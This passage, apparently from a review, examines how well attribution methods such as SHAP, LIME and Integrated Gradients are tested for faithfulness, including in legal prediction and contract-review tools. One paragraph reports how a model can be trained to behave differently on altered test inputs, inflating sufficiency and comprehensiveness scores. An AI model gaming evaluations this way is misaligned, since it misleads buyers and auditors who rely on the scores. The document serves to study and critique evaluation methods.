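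A guarantee about nearby inputs can also make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues proved that this works for gradients if the model's steepness has a limit. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the gradient is 0.025 per €1,000, and guarantees that it changes by no more than 0.01 for each further €1,000 up to €42,000. The score at €42,000 must then be at least 0.63. An extra €2,000 of income would raise the score, but might not raise it to 0.65.

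Validators often want to know whether a model uses a feature at all, and some drop features whose SHAP values are small on average. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed models that clearly depend on a feature even though its SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. This can happen because marginal SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel out the feature's effect on real cases. If validators shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, a small average does guarantee that the feature can be dropped with little effect on the model's outputs. The guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP even when its estimates of the Shapley values are poor.

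These results concern a fixed model, but organisations also retrain their models. Caraker and colleagues proved that if features are correlated, no method can rank all of them, reflect each model faithfully and also give the same ranking after retraining. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Rankings can be unstable even for linear models, because some fitting methods keep one of two correlated features and drop the other. In their credit example, retraining on the same data makes income the most important feature about half the time and the ratio of debt to income the rest of the time. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models cut such reversals to below 1%, but features that matter equally are then tied, and the average no longer explains the one model that made the decision.

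## How is faithfulness tested, and what do recent tests find?

The mathematical properties of an attribution method don't guarantee that its scores accurately describe a particular model. Researchers therefore test the scores by changing the input, the model or the training data and checking whether the results fit the attribution.

### Keeping and removing the highlighted text

The usual tests treat the highlighted text as a rationale, a passage offered as the basis for the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for comparing explanations, proposed two measures:

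sufficiency = score for the full text − score for the rationale alone

comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score for the text without the rationale

Confusingly, low sufficiency is good, because it means that the rationale alone produces nearly the same score. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the score falls a lot without the rationale. The invented clause scores 0.60 in full, which gives these results:

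| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| A and B | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Phrase A does well on both measures. A and B together seem to do even better, but their sufficiency is negative because removing C, the carve-out that had lowered the model's score, raises the score to 0.90. If lower sufficiency is always better, A and B beat the whole clause, which reproduces the model's score exactly. A method therefore gets a better result for omitting the carve-out than for including it. Using the absolute value would help, since A would then get 0.10 and the pair 0.30. Negative values also occur with real models. LIME's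 sufficiency averaged −0.079 on one of the ERASER datasets.

Most attribution methods score every word, so testers have to decide how many words make up the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues averaged results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and included a random ranking for comparison. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for the random ranking. But when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the random ranking's 0.487.

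Another version counts only whether the decision changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses this version and alters the same number of tokens for every method, so that a method can't score higher by highlighting more text. For the clause, A alone passes both tests, since keeping only A preserves the flag and removing A clears it. A and B together also pass both, so this version doesn't distinguish the two rationales, though it does avoid the odd reward for a score of 0.90.

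### Text the model has never seen

Deleting phrase A leaves "The supplier for any loss whatsoever, save as required by law", which is ungrammatical. As with any test that removes text, a drop in the model's score could mean that A mattered or that the model handles ungrammatical sentences badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a classifier's accuracy can fall on images unlike those it was trained on. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

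Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains new networks on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the method found pixels that mattered. They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed high until the test began removing the informative features. On real photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the results from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better.

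Retraining avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data, but the retrained network is not the one that made the decision. Suppose a company's classifier relies on phrase A, and clauses containing A also tend to come on one supplier's letterhead. A retrained classifier could learn the letterhead instead and stay accurate without A, and ROAR would then make A look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. ROAR may help a developer choose between methods, but it is a poor way to check the explanation of a disputed decision. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

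A developer can also improve test results by exploiting how altered text differs from normal text. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved sufficiency and comprehensiveness results without changing a model's predictions or explanations on normal inputs. This is possible because a complete text, a rationale alone and a text with its rationale removed all look different, so a model can treat them differently. For example, a version of the clause classifier could behave normally on complete clauses, return 0.60 when it sees only the rationale, and return 0 when the rationale is missing. With A as the rationale, sufficiency would improve from 0.10 to 0 and comprehensiveness from 0.40 to 0.60, but lawyers using the tool would see no difference. A buyer should therefore be cautious about these figures if the vendor could have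 trained the model to do well on them.

### Tests with a known answer

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the experiment with randomly labelled digits, in which meaningless maps still showed the outline of a zero. In a second test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

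Plain gradients changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed, so it can't be explaining what the network learned. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible, largely because the method multiplies gradients by the input. A tool that shades words by the size of their scores and ignores the signs would hide the change in signs.

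Adebayo and colleagues offer these tests as a way to reject methods. Passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a program that turned the model's weights into random colours would also pass. A failure can also depend on the data, because in a picture of one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both trace the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed on these images.

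Researchers can also plant a feature whose effect they know. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes one such protocol for text classifiers. For contracts, a developer could add a made-up word to some training clauses and label all of those clauses for flagging. The developer would check that the trained model flags other clauses when they contain the word, then see whether each attribution method ranks the word first. In the paper's experiments with four popular methods, some settings that earlier work had dismissed did better than the recommended ones. The protocol is a fair test of whether a method can expose a crude shortcut, but it is less informative about an ordinary clause, where the method has to divide credit between A and B and account for a phrase that matters only when A is present.

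Different tests often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where the results conflict. If an organisation reports only one measure, its choice of measure has probably affected the result, intentionally or not.

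### Agreement with measured changes

A more precise definition appeared in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only in relation to a particular model, a set of interventions (such as masking words) and a tolerance. It has to meet two conditions. Under the first, agreement, the attribution must predict the effect of each intervention closely enough:

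|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the tolerance. The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training prepared it for altered inputs of that kind.

We can check the first condition for the clause by adding up the scores of the removed phrases and comparing the total with the actual fall in the model's score, counting a rise as a negative fall.

| Phrases removed | Actual fall | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by Shapley values |
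|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.217 |
| C | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.133 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.633 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.283 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.083 |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out predicts single deletions perfectly because it measured them, but it is wrong by as much as 0.30 when several phrases are deleted at once. The Shapley values are never wrong by more than 0.167. If the test uses only single deletions and a tolerance of 0.05, leave-one-out meets it and the Shapley values don't. Only the Shapley values pass when the test includes any deletions and the tolerance is 0.20. A claim that explanations are faithful is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies which changes the explanations predict and how closely.

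If the classifier was trained only on complete clauses, neither column meets the second condition. Madsen and colleagues argue that SHAP and similar methods usually fail it because they replace words with zeros or random tokens that the model was not trained to handle. They propose masking words during training so that gaps become normal inputs, and they have built a language model this way. The definition suits the kind of model they build, but the argument for it doesn't depend on their model.

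However, masking during training can make the test misleading, because their model learns by guessing the hidden words. "For any loss whatsoever, save as required by law" strongly suggests an exclusion of liability, so a model that had learned to fill gaps might still flag the clause with A hidden. Removing A would then have little effect, and a lawyer could wrongly conclude that the model's decision does not depend on exclusions of liability.

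### Tests on large language models

Removal tests are harder to interpret for large language models because these models can answer from information learned in training. If a user asks whether a supplier can exclude liability for fraud, the model may give the same answer with or without the relevant sentence of the contract. The unchanged answer might mean that the model never relied on the highlighted sentence, or that it used its stored knowledge only after the sentence was removed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for these models, partly because of this stored knowledge and partly because altered inputs can contain patterns that the model exploits.

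Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a fault in two existing measures, one of sufficiency and one of comprehensiveness. The sufficiency measure treats each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping the word, and the comprehensiveness measure treats it as the probability of removing the word. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but when sufficiency is measured, a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores ranked second out of eight methods for sufficiency, ahead of Integrated Gradients and attention. Random scoring kept 80 words on average, while most of the other methods kept about 20 or fewer.

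Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose one method scores the three phrases at 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. The first keeps 1.26 phrases on average and the second 1.8. Taking the square roots of the first method's scores gives the second's, so any difference in their original results came only from how much text they kept.

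With this correction, Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification and two text-generation datasets. Random scores came last on both models in the sufficiency test, as they should. But in the comprehensiveness test, they had a better average than three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, it leads only because of a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores are much larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset, three other methods, including raw attention, would have higher averages. They also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model to do best on these same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default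 settings.

The ranking also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text, as it normally does. When Huang and Chan kept the original weights, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh out of nine for comprehensiveness on one model but stayed first on the other. Raw attention ranked first on Mistral under ordinary deletion, which counted changed decisions on the three classification datasets, but it had ranked no higher than fourth on either model in the corrected comprehensiveness test.

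In both tests, the methods beat random scores only when the expected share was above about half of the text, and a highlight usually covers far less than that. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, these results don't support the idea that a few highlighted words contain the basis for the answer.

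### Explaining text that a model writes

A language model predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so different questions about the same word can have different answers. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model writing the French word "noir". The preceding French words may have contributed most to the prediction, but someone who asks where the meaning came from should get the English word "black". The same attribution method produces a different map for each question, and neither map is wrong.

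Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tried to trace influence back through the words the model had already written. Suppose a model reads a liability clause and a definitions clause, writes a sentence of analysis, and gives its verdict. The analysis draws 0.8 of its influence from the liability clause and 0.2 from the definitions clause. The verdict draws 0.1 directly from the liability clause, 0.3 from the definitions clause and 0.6 from the analysis. If we count only direct influence, the definitions clause matters more than the liability clause. Their method, CAGE, adds the influence that passes through the analysis, so the liability clause gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the definitions clause gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

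Researchers tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a deletion test, they replaced the sentences of each prompt with end-of-text markers, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the original answer became less probable. CAGE improved on direct influence in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on mathematics questions.

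The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different measure, for which Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics questions and checked whether each original sentence received a roughly equal share of the attribution. This measures whether the explanation matches what a good solver would need. A model might reach the answer from only some of the original sentences, and a faithful explanation would then score poorly.

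The deletion results are better evidence, and such consistent gains probably mean that direct influence alone misses something. But end-of-text markers in the middle of a prompt are strange inputs too, and several of the underlying attribution methods use the same markers to compute their scores. CAGE also sets negative influences to zero because they made the totals unstable. Walker and Ewetz accept this as a simplification, but in a contract it would erase a carve-out that counted against the flag.

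Tests of written reasoning can also give wrong results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several measures on two models, one of which was predicted to show more faithful reasoning. One measure, based on blocking attention to parts of the text, found a clear difference between the models but ranked them in the wrong order. A large and statistically significant difference is therefore not enough to show that a measure works.

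Even less can be tested when a closed model returns only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to recognise which prompt sentences go with which parts of a response, then use it to train a program that picks out the influential sentences. They describe their approach as observational rather than causal. A contract sentence could closely match the response without having affected it.

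### Effects on a model's internal features

Researchers now also apply attribution methods to a model's internal features, which are patterns in the numbers it computes while producing an output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, examined 32,768 such features in one layer of GPT-2 Small, using sentences from film reviews. They trained simple classifiers to predict sentiment from the features, then computed SHAP and other attributions for these classifiers. To measure each feature's actual effect, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

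For the nonlinear classifier, three attribution methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP had a correlation of 0.279 with the size of the effects and no significant correlation with their direction. Matching results from SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore do not confirm that either is faithful.

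Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, either adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleting the only word that expressed a sentiment. They tested whether the attributions identified the features whose activity had changed. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so most of them did have an effect, even though SHAP did little better than chance at identifying the changed features.

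Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. But the edits weren't equal, since adding a whole clause changes more than deleting one word. The attributions also explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the classifiers and GPT-2. The result comes from one small, old model on one task, but it is a reason for caution when something missing could explain a decision, such as a liability cap the supplier left out or a document an applicant did not send.

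### From a benchmark to one decision

An average can hide wide variation between explanations. If a vendor reports an average comprehensiveness of 0.30 on a thousand contract clauses, every clause might have a value of 0.30, or half might have 0.60 and the other half zero. In the second case, half of the highlights mark text that makes no difference to the model's score. In Walker and Ewetz's mathematics test, one of the best improvements raised average coverage from 0.196 to 0.458, but the standard deviation was 0.28, so many individual explanations were far worse than the average.

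An average is useful for choosing between methods if the test data resemble the organisation's own. A company could also check a random sample of its own clauses. If the attribution predicted the effect of masking within 0.05 for 95 clauses out of 100, the company could reasonably expect similar accuracy on the next ordinary clause. But the clauses and loan applications that people dispute are more likely to be unusual, and the method may be least reliable on unusual inputs.

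When a decision is disputed, somebody has to test the explanation on that particular decision. For the invented clause, the company could report that removing "accepts no liability" lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.20 and clears the flag, and that the phrase's Shapley value predicted the drop to within 0.02. If the model can handle clauses with missing phrases, this is evidence that the flag depended on that phrase. It doesn't show what would happen if the supplier changed the wording to "accepts limited liability".

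## Do highlighted passages match a lawyer's reasons?

Legal software highlights text in two main settings. In contract review, a tool marks the words associated with a flag. In legal prediction, a model predicts the outcome or the applicable laws from the facts of a case, and the tool marks the facts behind the prediction.

People who build these tools argue that highlights make a prediction quick to check. In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, Atri (2026) describes compliance teams that must trace each finding to a specific clause and explain it, when their decisions may rest on thousands of pages. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) add that users can easily discard a prediction whose explanation makes no sense, and that such predictions are more likely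 to be wrong.

Used this way, a highlight shows a lawyer which text to check. If a tool marks "accepts no liability", the lawyer can read the words, compare them with the company's policy and decide within seconds. The decision then rests on the lawyer's reading, so it may not matter much whether the highlight is faithful. This argument is good when the marked words are all the lawyer needs. It is weaker when the important text is elsewhere, and it doesn't help an organisation that presents the highlight as the reason for its decision.

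### Attention over the sentences of a case

Pawar and colleagues built a model that predicts which sections of the Indian Penal Code, or which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, apply to a case. Each statute has its own attention heads, with queries computed from the statute's text, and the sentences in the case text with the highest weights serve as the explanation. The model turns each sentence into a vector separately, so a high weight on one sentence can't really reflect the content of its neighbour, which was a problem with attention in recurrent networks.

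To test the explanations, they gave the model only the highlighted sentences, then everything except those sentences.

| Cases | Predictions tested | Prediction survives with only the highlighted sentences | Prediction disappears without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | 59,087 | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 1,657 | 90.2% | 12.2% |

For the European cases, the model made the same prediction 90.2% of the time from the highlighted sentences alone, but also 88% of the time without them. Pawar and colleagues suspect that long case descriptions repeat the same facts. That is plausible, but if it's true, they overstate the role of the highlighted sentences by calling them "most responsible" for the prediction. They also give no figures for randomly chosen sentences, so we can't tell how much the 90.2% depends on using attention to choose them.

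Some case descriptions in the data give away the answer. In one, the police registered an offence under sections 498A and 324, both among the sections the model has to predict. A model could copy these numbers, and faithful highlighting would mark them, although no lawyer would accept that as a reason. Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the text to prevent this.

### The human rights court study

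Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) made the most direct comparison with a lawyer's reasons in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They studied models that read the facts of a case and predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

They began by checking existing datasets and found serious errors. A dataset from 2019 labels 5,263 cases as non-violations, but only 1,143 are. Most of the others are inadmissible applications, which the Court rejects without deciding whether a violation occurred. In some, the Court did find a violation, but its conclusion lacked the keywords used to identify violations. A 2021 dataset was much better, with 40 errors among 1,045 supposed non-violations. A model trained on the 2019 labels could learn to recognise inadmissible applications, and even a perfect explanation would then highlight reasons for inadmissibility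 rather than reasons for finding no violation.

Namazov and colleagues therefore built a new dataset from the Court's public database, with filters designed by a legal expert. It has 1,573 cases without a violation and 15,221 with one. Their experiments used all the non-violations and an equal number of violations, chosen to preserve the mix of articles and years. They trained LegalBERT on these cases, splitting each document into chunks and adding attention between the chunks so that the model could process the whole document. The model reached an F1 of 0.77.

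They then extracted rationales with two methods. MaRC gives every token a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values until the kept text preserves the prediction, the rest does not, and the kept text forms a few short passages. ISR starts with seven ways of scoring tokens, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention and random numbers. For each case, it tries passages of different lengths from each scoring method and picks the combination of method and length that changes the prediction most when the passage is masked.

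Namazov and colleagues measured faithfulness with versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness for which higher is better. Both compare the change in the model's confidence from keeping or removing a passage with the change from masking the entire document. In the invented clause, masking everything lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.10, a fall of 0.50. Keeping only phrase A limits the fall to 0.10, so A's sufficiency is 0.80. Removing only A causes a fall of 0.40, so its comprehensiveness is also 0.80.

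| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Only MaRC does well on both measures, as expected, since it searches for text with exactly these two properties. ISR selects for something close to comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency is barely better than random. Attention and Integrated Gradients have lower comprehensiveness than random scores. When the researchers removed the top tokens and retrained the classifier, attention did best instead, and ISR did better than MaRC.

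### What the legal experts found

To compare the highlighted passages with legal reasons, Namazov and colleagues chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One expert, who knew the article and the outcome, read the facts and marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert then saw only the passages extracted by the first expert, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether each set as a whole supported a violation and was sufficient to infer one.

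The second expert found that ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many passages were fragments with no verb or subject, or stopped just before the important fact. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a disputed flat, ISR's 25 passages included "sold the", "and that" and several paragraph numbers followed by the start of a date. The expert called them random words. The first expert had marked fewer and longer passages, often whole paragraphs, that described the events in order. MaRC's problem was not a lack of text, since its passages totalled 5,183 tokens over the ten cases and the first expert's totalled 3,959.

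The study is small, and despite the paper's title, one expert gave the main verdicts. The expert could probably tell which passages a person had chosen, because the models' passages were in lower case and often broken off. The expert also saw the passages without the document, which made the test harder than real work, where a lawyer can read the sentence around a highlight. An earlier round with five other cases partly addresses this problem, because several experts judged each passage with the case in front of them. By majority vote, only 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages supported a violation. The researchers left these judgments out of their main analysis because they learned so little from single passages.

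Expert reviews like this cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the second expert. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 70B did best, scoring 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support. The test used only 30 sets of passages, so the true values could be close to zero. Gemma 2 27B scored −0.03 and −0.23. Giving the models examples of the expert's judgments improved Gemma's results but worsened Llama's.

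A model can also reach the same verdict as the expert for a different reason. Gemma's verdict that the *Malayevy* fragments did not support a violation matched the expert's, but its stated reason was that they described a property dispute rather than interference with private or family life. This explanation drew a legal argument from text that the expert considered meaningless, and the argument went against the violation the Court had found. All three models used as judges are now old, and current ones may do better.

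### How a faithful highlight can differ from a legal reason

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness compare a highlight with the model's output, so a highlight can score well on both even if it has little to do with the law. Suppose courts often find a violation when proceedings have lasted for years. Descriptions of these cases contain many dates, and a classifier could learn to predict a violation whenever it sees enough of them. A rationale made of dates would then be sufficient and comprehensive, but a lawyer would find the dates useless without knowing who caused the delay and whether the case was complicated.

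But MaRC's high scores don't prove that the classifier reasons like this. MaRC searches for any fragments that produce the right output, so it may find some that produce it in isolation but had little influence in the full document. The classifier may also handle such fragments unreliably, as in other removal tests. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions lack genuine legal grounds, but their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the extracted passages don't give a lawyer adequate grounds.

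Staliūnaitė and colleagues found almost no correlation between attributions and the facts that courts had relied on. They also altered the model's internal vectors so that a simple classifier could no longer detect certain legal concepts in them, then checked whether the predictions got worse. The largest fall in F1 was 0.26, which was not statistically significant, and they conclude that the model doesn't reliably use legal reasoning. The evidence from this second test is weak. A fall of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be large if it were real, and the classifier had failed to find many of the concepts even before the change, so there was little to erase.

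An example from Staliūnaitė and colleagues shows how a relevant highlight can still mislead. In a dispute over access to a child, the model correctly predicted that the Court would find no breach of the right to a fair trial. One method gave its highest score to a paragraph about the father's failure to submit documents, which fits the prediction. Its second-highest score went to a paragraph about another person's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which they read as support for the father's complaint. Integrated Gradients gave its highest score to a paragraph favouring the father. A lawyer would find all three paragraphs relevant, but the last two support the opposite result.

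### Closer agreement in Indian appeals

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. The researchers explained a model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts, and compared the explanation scores with passages that law students had marked as important. They measured agreement with AUROC, where guessing gives about 0.5, and adjusted it for passage length.

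| Method | Agreement with law students |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

The texts probably explain much of the difference from the European results. The Indian documents include the judges' own reasoning. In the example Rawal and colleagues print, the court states the proper test and concludes that a company can't deduct a payment from its taxes. A model and a law student can both pick out a passage like that. The European models were given only the facts, so there were no stated reasons to find. Reviewing a contract is closer to the European situation, since a clause seldom explains why it is acceptable.

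The explanation that agrees most with the students also isn't necessarily the most faithful to the model. Rawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they measured only alignment with the students' judgment. Their method, Rule of Thumb, leaves the input unchanged and learns from a large set of existing predictions how much each word helps someone guess the model's output. If clauses containing "whatsoever" usually get flagged because they also contain "accepts no liability", "whatsoever" could get a high score even if the model ignores it.

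### Changing the model changes the highlights

Retraining a model to make it fairer can also change its explanations. El Kacemi and colleagues tested how a change intended to reduce stereotypes affected explanations of human-rights predictions. During training, they pushed apart the model's vectors for words with opposite meanings related to warmth or competence. Over five training runs, the average difference in prediction rates between groups hardly changed, going from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. Accuracy also stayed about the same. But SHAP's sufficiency score (lower is better) got worse in every run, rising on average from 0.128 to 0.170 when only the top 5% of tokens were kept. Pairing the words at random had a similar effect, so targeting stereotypes does not explain the change.

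El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors can't use the quality of explanations as a sign of fairness, and the results support this. It is less clear whether the explanations became less faithful. For the original model, keeping 10% of the tokens instead of 1% improved sufficiency only from 0.129 to 0.128. Since ten times as much text made almost no difference, the measure may mostly reflect how the model responds to a nearly empty document.

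The size of the scores also depends on the model. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, compared four models that identify sentences in which a court overrules earlier law. Their F1 scores were almost equal, from 0.962 to 0.970, but the average total of their Integrated Gradients scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.84. A contract tool that colours every word above a fixed score could therefore highlight many more words after switching models, even if the new model was no better at the task.

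### Clauses that depend on other clauses

Scores for single words or passages can't show how the meaning of one contract clause depends on others. "The supplier accepts no liability for any loss whatsoever" is a broad exclusion if "loss" has its ordinary meaning, but a much narrower one if a definition on page 2 limits "loss" to lost profits. Another clause might make an exception for late delivery, and a third might apply the exclusion only after the first year.

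Suppose a version of the invented classifier reads whole contracts and flags those that score at least 0.50. One contract contains the exclusion and the narrow definition. Another contains the same exclusion and a promise to carry insurance, which lowers the model's risk score whether or not the exclusion is there.

| | Exclusion and definition | Exclusion and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither passage | 0.20 | 0.20 |
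| Score with the exclusion only | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Score with the other passage only | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Score with both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value of the exclusion | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of the other passage | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The attributions are identical, but a lawyer would treat the contracts differently. In the first, the definition changes what the exclusion means, so the lawyer has to read the two together. In the second, the insurance makes the exclusion more tolerable without changing its scope. Scoring pairs of passages would reveal that the definition and the exclusion interact and that the insurance and the exclusion don't, but the lawyer still couldn't learn from a score that one passage defines a term in the other.

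*COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) represents these relations directly. It uses a language model to turn a contract into a graph of clauses joined by typed links. One clause can complement another, define a term in it, make an exception to it, depend on it, conflict with it, or come before or after it in a sequence. A human reviewer judged about 91% of the links correct in a sample of ten contracts. A tool could use the graph to show a lawyer the exclusion together with the definition and the exceptions that affect it. But the graph describes only the contract, and a classifier might reach its decision without using any of the links.

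Singh and colleagues used the graphs to create 4,700 scenarios from 633 contracts. In each, deciding whether a company had complied, had not complied, or was not covered required reading several clauses. Without special training, the models were right 34% to 57% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Training on the scenarios raised accuracy by 22 to 43 percentage points. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, so the scenarios may differ from real disputes. Still, the low starting scores suggest that some models can do well on single clauses without learning how clauses work together.

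Sometimes the problem with a contract is a missing clause. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites an American case in which the lack of a waiver of consequential damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee. A highlight can't mark missing words. At best, it could mark where a lawyer would expect them.

One benchmark contains more than 7,500 contracts altered to include omissions, misused terms, conflicts between sections and other flaws. The four models tested on it, now well behind the best, often missed subtle flaws and had even more trouble explaining why the flaws mattered legally. These contracts would be useful for testing attributions, because the benchmark records where each flaw is and, for conflicts within a contract, which text the flaw contradicts. When a model finds a conflict, a tester could check whether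 it depends on both clauses and whether the highlights include both.

None of the contract studies discussed here measures whether attributions are faithful to the model. The evidence on faithfulness in legal text comes from court cases, and it is hard to say how well it applies to contracts. Contract language is more standardised, so a classifier that relies on one familiar phrase might produce highlights that are both faithful and sensible to a lawyer. The highlights could be much worse when a model has to combine a definition, an exception and a deadline. A vendor that claims faithful highlights for contracts would need to test them on contracts, including some in which the answer depends on several clauses.

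### Sending uncertain clauses to people

Atri's system avoids part of the problem by leaving difficult clauses to people. It scores how well a clause satisfies a rule and uses two thresholds. It decides automatically if the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends the clause to a reviewer if the score is in between. Atri chose the thresholds to automate as many decisions as possible while keeping errors among them to at most 2% on a set of validation examples. On new examples, the two versions of the system gave these results:

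| | Ordinary training | Extra weight on rare positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Errors among automatic decisions | 1.15% | 3.18% |
| Errors if the plain classifier decides everything | 0.90% | 3.02% |

Sending some clauses to people did not lower the error rate on the rest, as Atri acknowledges, and the second version exceeded the 2% limit. The error rates are also misleadingly low, because only about 0.6% of the examples were positive. A program that called everything negative would make fewer errors than either version. With ordinary training, the classifier found 20% of the positive cases. The extra weight raised this to 97.5%, but more than 80% of the cases it then marked as positive were false alarms.

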